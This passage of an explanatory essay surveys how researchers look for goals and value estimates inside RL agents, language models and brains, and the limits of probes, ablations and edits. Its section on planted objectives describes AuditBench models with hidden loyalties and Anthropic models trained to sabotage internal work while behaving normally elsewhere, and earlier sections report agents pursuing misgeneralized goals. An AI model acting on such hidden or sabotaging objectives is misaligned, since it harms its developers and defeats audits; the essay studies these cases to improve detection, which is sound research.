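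An agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

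More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. In the 2023 follow-up, an agent that continued learning in the changed levels without any reward information would turn back for a coin. These remedies take little effort, but the first two require somebody to realise that the coin's position needs varying.

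Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but only a fairly large region stopped the agent from relying on location.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials.
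- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

The keys are the most interesting case because during training they were a means of earning the reward rather than something that coincided with it. The agent kept collecting them after they had stopped being useful, so by the persistent-outcome definition, it had learned to seek keys.

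The CoinRun agent fits that definition less well. It kept running past the end wall whenever it could, so it wasn't trying to reach the wall. Running right is a direction rather than an outcome it could achieve. The agent could be described as having the objective of running right, or equally as having a tendency to go right and a set of skills for getting past obstacles. Both descriptions predict its behaviour in most levels, and that behaviour gives little reason to prefer one of them.

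### A network that sometimes goes for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In this agent's training mazes, the cheese was always within the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives each maze as a small colour image.

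The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. A regression using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for walking distance. Only walking distance should affect an agent that compares route lengths, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to trigger the pursuit.

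About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the location did not. A different cheese location would not be expected to change the move in every maze, because two locations often call for the same move at the fork.

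The researchers could often redirect the network by changing a single number. They set one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5 and removed no other information. The network then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less reliably when the target was far from the network's usual path to the corner, and sometimes the network did not go to the target, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

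Mini and colleagues measured reliability by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 after the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after a similar edit to all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the network would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a detour, though some targets were much easier to reach than others. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

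They also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. By contrast, adding a "top-right vector", derived from a maze whose corner extended higher, drew the network to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

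Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as goal representations, but the channels may represent only where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. Similarly, moving the image of the dock on the robot's camera would redirect the robot without changing its goal. The maze has only one object to seek, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two possibilities. A network trained to fetch either cheese or a gem, depending on a cue, would allow a better test. Editing its goal should send it to the gem without changing its record of where both objects are.

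### Goal representations in later agents

A *goal-conditioned* agent receives its goal as an input, so a researcher already knows what the goal is. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied agents that learn to represent each state, including the goal, as a list of numbers. The agents headed for the nearest region whose representation was similar to the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. The researchers then gave a patch of states in one of four rooms the same representation as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal.

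This edit changed what counted as similar to the goal without moving the goal, so it gives more evidence about the objective than a false cheese does. However, the edited representations belonged to the critic, which trains the actor. The agent may have learned to visit the patch through that training, so the detours don't show that it uses the representation each time it chooses a move.

Language models receive their goals as text, but they may pursue other things as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating grids of letters and symbols to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

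The key was useless without the door, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them passing a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The model therefore favoured the key, although the instructions gave the key no value. The model may have a weak tendency to collect keys, like the agent with the chests. It may also have inferred from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do, that a key was probably there for a reason. Giving the useless object a neutral name would help to distinguish between these explanations.

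Probes recovered a map of the approximate positions of the model and the goal from the same model's activity, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. Such a map makes some failures easier to interpret. If the model moves to the wrong square and its map places the goal there, the model has the wrong location for the goal but may still be pursuing the right one.

### Models with a planted objective

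Researchers can test a method for finding objectives on models whose objectives they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a hidden loyalty. Asking the models about these behaviours does not reveal them. An automated auditor investigates each model with a set of tools, and the researchers can change the tools and compare the results.

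Anthropic ran a related test of its own audits in 2026. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and then audited them blind. The models sabotaged work inside Anthropic but generally behaved normally elsewhere. An auditor who tested them only in ordinary use could therefore miss the problem, just as someone who tested the maze network only with nearby cheese would never learn about the corner. Anthropic didn't train these models to hide, so they should be easier to find than a model that evades an audit.

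A planted behaviour isn't necessarily an objective. A model trained to argue against AI regulation may have learned only to produce such arguments when the subject comes up. To show that it seeks an outcome, a researcher would have to block that way of influencing people and check whether the model finds another. A successful audit is useful evidence that a method can detect the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the method could locate the agent's objective.

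Planting a behaviour may also leave its own clues. The AuditBench paper cites 2025 work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who reported that training a model on a narrow task leaves clearly readable traces in its activity. A tool that detects such traces could do well on planted behaviours but miss an objective that developed gradually during ordinary training. It would help to also test the tool on models with nothing planted, to count false alarms, and on models given equally narrow but harmless training.

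### The case against a common scale of value

All these searches assume that there is a stored objective to find. A sceptic can reply that training selects only for behaviour, and that a set of tendencies, each triggered by some feature of the situation, can earn as much reward as a stored objective. Neuroscientists have had a version of this argument for years. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that brains may not normally compute value when they choose. "Value" here means the worth of a single item on one scale that covers everything from juice to free time, which is closer to a reward than to the value estimates of reinforcement learning.

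They first observe that choosing doesn't require such a scale. Anyone can pick between an orange and a car without pricing either. People often compare flats one attribute at a time, such as rent and then size, instead of giving each flat a total score. Honeybee swarms choose between nest sites that differ in about 20 attributes, although each scout checks only three or four attributes, and badly. Support then builds for competing sites until one wins. A researcher recording the scouts would find signals that correlate with a site's overall quality, but no bee computes it.

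Choices also often don't fit a single scale. People can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different ways of measuring their preferences give different answers. In one experiment, people learned which of two options gave rewards more often and, separately, which of two others led to punishment less often. Later they tended to choose the better option from the punishing pair over the worse option from the rewarding pair, although the option from the rewarding pair was worth more. They seemed to have learned which option was better in each pair, as a learner that trains a policy without values would.

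Hayden and Niv then reinterpret the orbitofrontal neurons that seem to encode value. In a 1999 experiment, such neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks like the result of a comparison, whereas values on a common scale should be the inputs to one. Neurons that only identify the options can also be mistaken for value neurons. If a neuron responds to three juices in a random order of strength, that order has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the order of the juices' values and a 1 in 6 chance of reversing it, so a third of such neurons would appear to rise or fall with value.

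Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that experimenters infer value from choices, so attention, arousal and anything else that influences choice will correlate with the inferred value. They ask for evidence that these other influences would not produce. If neurons encode value, they should respond the same way to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as to one picture that promises 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen that pair before. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter makes the animal like an option more, for example through repeated exposure, without changing what the option is worth.

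### Replies from the value-neuron laboratories

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, which has recorded many of these neurons, accepts that choices alone cannot show whether an animal computes values. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, argue that the neurons matter for this reason. If an animal behaved as if it compared values without computing any, it would be surprising to find neurons whose firing increases linearly with the values inferred from its choices.

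They also found a case in which choices did not match value signals. In 241 sessions, two monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, shown either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys favoured the second one. They may have valued a juice more when it came second, or the bias may have arisen while they were comparing the offers. Both explanations predict the same choices, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them. The bias appeared only in the neurons involved in the comparison, not in those that encoded the value of an offer.

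This comes close to the separation of value from preference that Hayden and Niv had asked for. However, each of these offer-value neurons follows only one of the two juices, so it might encode the amount of that juice rather than its worth. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* provides evidence against this. Monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks, and as they became sated on one drink, they demanded more of the other to compensate. The neurons' responses changed along with these preferences, which an amount signal would not do.

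Stimulation experiments suggest that the signals affect choice. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, an interview published by Washington University in St. Louis, the researchers explain that stimulating the area during one of two successive offers changed only that offer's value. In a second experiment, they raised the value of both offers by different amounts, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards the offer whose value rose more. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of offers without altering their values.

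Results from rats conflict on whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before when researchers silenced the middle part of this area, and earlier work had found the same for the outer part. Yet *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum to make such decisions.

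The two sides also disagree about whether the code is relative. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) argues that these neurons respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternative, while Hayden and Niv read most of the evidence the other way. A result from Hayden's group may point to a compromise. *Abstract Value Encoding in Neural Populations But Not Single Neurons* (2023) found no detectable overlap in five brain regions between the codes for risky and safe options, even when monkeys valued them equally. But it did find abstract value in the combined activity of many neurons, which a search limited to single neurons would have missed.

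*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends a more modest version of the theory, in which animals may use a common scale when learning, deciding, or both. This version is easier to defend but harder to refute. Together, the recordings and stimulation are good evidence that some monkeys compute something like value when they choose between drinks. They don't show that brains use one scale for everything, or that an agent needs such a scale to choose well.

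### Evidence that would separate the views in a network

Several of the tests neuroscientists want are easy to run on an artificial agent. Suppose an agent chooses between doors and can see what lies behind each. Coins give a reward of 1 and gems a reward of 2, but training never shows two coins behind the same door. If the network's actor uses a common scale, two coins should produce the same activity along that scale as one gem, and the agent should be indifferent between them. If the network has only learned to rank the objects it saw in training, we would have no reason to expect either result. The test has to examine the actor because a critic adds up rewards whether or not the actor uses a common scale.

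The experiment with rewards and punishments also transfers well. The agent learns in one room to choose between doors with rewards of 10 and 6, and in another between doors with rewards of −2 and −8. The researcher then offers it the 6 door and the −2 door. An agent that compares values takes the 6, but an agent that has learned only which door to prefer in each room will tend to take the −2, because it learned to choose that door and to avoid the 6.

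Editing the agent's internals can test the same idea. A researcher could find one edit that makes coins more attractive relative to gems, and another that makes shells more attractive relative to feathers. If both edits work by raising an item's worth on a shared scale, then raising coins and shells by equal amounts should leave the exchange rate between them unchanged. If the agent has a separate preference for each pair, the two edits should have no consistent effect on the choice between coins and shells.

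An agent could compare several goals on one scale, so a common scale would not show that it stores a single objective. If it does store one, the same edit should redirect it in every situation it can handle. The maze network failed this test. The false cheese redirected it well in some parts of the maze and poorly in others, and the two steering vectors each worked in only one direction. These results fit the sceptic's picture of several tendencies better than they fit a single objective, though the undiscovered cheese circuits could also explain why the edits were weak.

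A failed edit can always mean that the researcher edited the wrong place, so the sceptical view needs a test that doesn't depend on finding the right one. A researcher could write down the best single objective and the best list of triggered tendencies, of equal length, fit both to some environments, and compare how well they predict behaviour in environments that differ in ways neither description was written to cover. If the agent has one objective, the description of that objective should still predict its behaviour when the maze gains water, doors or a second floor. An agent with only triggered tendencies is likely to need another entry on the list for each new kind of maze.

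## What lesions and edits of a network can prove

Probes, ablations, and both successful and failed edits can mislead researchers. Researchers offer four kinds of result as evidence that an agent uses a quantity such as a value estimate or a goal. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and gives a case where each is insufficient.

| Result | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
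| A probe decodes the quantity | The information is present | Neurons predicted monkeys' decisions, but silencing them hardly affected performance |
| Removing it harms behaviour | The agent needs something in the removed part | Removing some transistors from a chip stopped only one video game, but those transistors had no special role in that game |
| Editing it changes behaviour as predicted | The edited activity can control the behaviour | An edit can work through a pathway that the network normally leaves idle |
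| The edit also works in new situations and leaves other abilities intact | The agent probably uses what the edit changed | Moving the dock in a robot's camera image redirects the robot everywhere without changing its goal |

### Decision signals in the parietal cortex

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing ramps up or down as evidence for a choice accumulates. They measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the choice when the stimulus stays the same (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

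When researchers injected a drug that silences neurons, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5% with MT silenced but by only 3.7% with LIP silenced, even though LIP had seemed the most likely place to find the decision. The LIP drop, measured over 21 sessions, was not statistically significant. The drug had worked, since the recorded neurons went quiet. In another task, where the monkeys could pick either target, silencing LIP also reduced their choices of targets on the opposite side by about 9%.

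Other brain areas might have taken over from the silenced LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no recovery within or across sessions. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less, and again saw no clear effect of silencing. They accepted that areas working in parallel could still make LIP unnecessary for this task.

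In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and concentrated on the earliest trials. All four monkeys became less likely to choose the target on the opposite side. The bias had nearly disappeared after 500 trials, and in three monkeys it also shrank from session to session, although the neurons stayed silent. The researchers conclude that "causation does not imply necessity".

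This is good evidence that LIP normally influences such choices, but weaker evidence that LIP weighs up the motion, because the monkeys became biased towards one side without consistently becoming less sensitive to it. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that one should expect a bias when the LIP in the other hemisphere still works.

A network with frozen weights can't relearn, but its later layers can still make up for a missing part within a single run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour.

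That 2025 paper traces many failed ablations to such backups. The remedy is to ablate the suspected backups together and to look at the agent's first few actions, before a network with memory can adapt.

A null result is evidence of absence only if the test could have detected what it was looking for. In Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, one test measured how far a direction in a language model's activity lay within a set of directions related to morality. At one position in the text, directions that belonged to the set scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that marked the top 5% of random directions. A low score there therefore couldn't show that a direction lay outside the set.

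### Lesions in a video-game chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, an early home computer microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors. The "behaviours" they studied were starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

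The researchers disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others when disabled, so a careless researcher could have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

These transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which sum binary digits. A game fails if it uses the broken operation while starting up and runs otherwise, and a fourth game might use a different mix of operations. Jonas and Kording point out that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

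Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. The activity of a few transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that the researchers examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another method reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. The chip does use both, but finding them explains little about how it computes.

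A chip differs from a brain in ways that matter for lesion experiments. Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, so one broken transistor can stop the whole thing, whereas brains can reorganise after damage. Neurons are also noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and warn against generalising too freely, but they argue that the chip should have been the easier case because it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment.

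Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, and many of them overlap in function, as in the brain. The exact proportions of harmless and fatal lesions in the chip therefore probably don't carry over to networks. The false "game transistors" are a more general problem, because they can appear wherever several tasks share parts but use them to different degrees.

Language models share parts in this way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each task, the researchers selected a *circuit*, which here means the MLP blocks and attention heads that mattered most. Attention heads are parts that move information between words. The usual test of a circuit is to compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing equally many random parts of the same types. For most tasks, removing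 the circuit did more damage.

But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference rose to 29.4 points when the researchers built circuits from individual neurons, but those circuits varied greatly from one example of a task to the next. A lesion study therefore needs to test how a lesion affects other tasks, and whether lesioning other tasks' circuits does similar damage to the task being studied.

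### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model too, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned and not what the network computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe to predict them, and subtracts its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on the real quantity − accuracy on the random labels

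Suppose a probe can tell from the activity of a robot's network whether the robot's current location has a high or low value, with 95% accuracy. The researcher then relabels each location by tossing a coin and retrains the probe. If the probe learns the random labels with 90% accuracy, it can memorise locations, and its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 85% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points and provides better evidence.

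Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Even a random network passes on information from its input, so a probe may succeed although the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to pictures of people. In the paper's own example, a simple probe used the activity of a language model with random weights to predict, to some extent, whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative.

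A researcher can repeat the whole analysis on, say, 20 copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. If the random copies also score high, the probe's success is no evidence that training caused the network to encode the quantity, though the trained network may still use it.

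### Ablations that miss the information or cause other damage

Researchers often delete the direction a probe found and check whether the network still performs its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that the deletion can leave the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no fact y in two units, so its activity is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second unit.

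Suppose two units both encode a variable y, and we lesion the first. If the later layers use the first unit, performance collapses even though y is still available in the second. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, even though the network may depend on y completely. Neither result shows whether the network needs y.

The control is to train a new probe after the ablation. Jiang did this in small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In every case tested, the new probe was as accurate as the original. Jiang then deleted directions one at a time until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted, and compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

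Deleting the larger set of directions reversed the conclusion on two of the three tasks. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting random directions removed less than 4%. In one network, however, the deletion left a new probe near chance but didn't affect performance. That network's performance didn't depend on the information at that layer, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

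On the third task, which involved nested brackets, even the random deletions did serious damage, because they removed 100 of the layer's 128 directions. An ablation can therefore remove too little or too much, and a researcher needs both the new probe and the random comparison to detect these errors.

Ablations and edits can also create activity that never occurs when the network runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's normal activity fills a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle.

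Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods produced activity that differed from the network's normal activity. Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it may also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. They propose comparing edited activity with normal activity, and penalizing the difference when training an edit. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept the edited activity closer to normal without making the edits less accurate.

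The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activity. Researchers use zeros, averages, or activity from another input, which is called resampling. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice affects the score commonly used to choose between circuits. That score measures how well a model's output is preserved when researchers replace everything outside the circuit.

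Of two circuits the same size, the score should favour the one that better reproduces the model's answers on new inputs. On a year-comparison task, it favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. In one network with a known mechanism, comparisons between the true circuit and altered versions were wrong 1.1% of the time with resampling ablation and 71.7% with zero ablation.

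Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure performance on new inputs, which gives resampling an advantage in this comparison. Still, a finding that depends on using zeros is suspect. Li and Subramani repeated their lesions with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

### Edits that work through an idle pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. For example, a network could receive a number x and return it. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output ignores the first unit and adds twice the second to the third. Since the second unit is always 0, the output comes entirely from the third.

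Suppose x is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The activity is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 it would be (5, 0, 5), a difference of (4, 0, 4). The researcher adds only the part of this difference that lies along a direction mixing the first two units equally, which is (2, 2, 0). The new activity is (3, 2, 1), and the output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit produces the intended output without changing the third unit, which normally carries x to the output.

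To detect this, the researcher can drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here the first unit, and repeat the edit. The second unit is 0 for both inputs, so copying it leaves the output at 1. The researcher can also check whether activity along the remaining direction varies when the network runs normally, which it never does in this network.

Some methods that learn which edit to make can learn a misleading one. Distributed alignment search learns which direction to copy from one run to another, usually by training the copy to produce the desired output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared such learned edits with copying the network's whole state at the same place, which involves no training. The learned edits often had a larger effect. In a small Qwen model, copying one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole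 state.

Editing one part of a network's state can move the output more than editing the whole state, because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole when changes are small. If the whole state moves the output by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. Most of this excess effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the edit to match the effect of the whole state instead of making its own effect as large as possible. A very strong edit is therefore not better evidence that someone has found the right place.

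Comparing an edit's effect with that of copying the whole state wouldn't reveal the problem in the toy network, because copying the whole state also changes the output from 1 to 5. Researchers need both checks. They also need random edits of similar size, like those Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, to find out how often any disturbance would produce the same behaviour.

These problems also affect comparisons between methods. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB* that distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables in language models, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Alignment search may have done better partly because it trains directly on the effects of edits.

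### What complete access makes possible

Katz and colleagues recorded 200 neurons in LIP and had to compare sessions with and without the drug. A researcher with a network's weights can record every unit, save the agent mid-episode, and run it from that same point with and without an edit. If the researcher also fixes the random numbers that the agent and its environment use, any difference between the two runs comes from the edit.

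A researcher can completely undo a lesion in a network and try thousands of others, including combined lesions of parts that may back each other up. The trained network can also be compared with an untrained one of the same design, a control that has no close equivalent in animal experiments. Copies saved during training can show whether a signal appeared before, after or together with the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

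However, Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages with their chip and still learned little about how it worked. Access makes a rival explanation easy to test, but someone still has to think of it and design the right experiment.

### A trial with known answers

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. For the agents discussed here, one team could build pairs that behave alike during training but work differently inside:

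- One agent computes action values and takes the highest, while its partner stores only action preferences.
- On the two-step task, one agent predicts where each choice leads, while its partner infers the hidden condition and applies a stored response.
- In a set of mazes, one agent steers towards a location in its memory, while its partner has memorised a turn for every junction.

Ordinary training can't guarantee these differences, so the builders would have to program the mechanism or train the network to follow a known one. *InterpBench* (2024) used the second approach to produce 86 small networks with known circuits. The networks are transformers, the type behind most language models.

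A second team would then test the agents without knowing which was which. It would decide beforehand which results count as "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", and submit its verdicts before seeing the answers. The agents should include untrained copies and agents in which the quantity is present but unused, such as an actor with a separate critic.

Suppose 20 agents use a value estimate and 20 don't, and the test says "yes" for 17 of the first group and 5 of the second. It has missed 15% of the real cases and has a false-positive rate of 25%. Whether that is good enough depends on how common such agents are. If only 1 in 10 agents outside the trial uses a value estimate, the probability that a "yes" is correct is

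0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.27

Almost three quarters of the positive verdicts would be wrong, even though the test did fairly well in the trial.

Existing trials cover only parts of this design. In *InterpBench*, the circuit-finding method ACDC was substantially better than an older method at recovering the true circuits, and statistically indistinguishable from a third. Geng and colleagues used ten of the *InterpBench* networks to test the scoring itself. Among the language models in *AuditBench*, behaviours planted through synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted through demonstrations, so a success rate from one kind of planting may not apply to another. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* used other models to write varied prompts.

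No published trial appears to have tested methods for finding value estimates, plans and goals in reinforcement learning agents under these conditions. Such a trial would be more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them, because artificial mechanisms may be tidier than those ordinary training produces. The builders could reduce this problem by including a few normally trained agents whose mechanisms researchers have worked out in detail, such as the Sokoban agent with its path channels.
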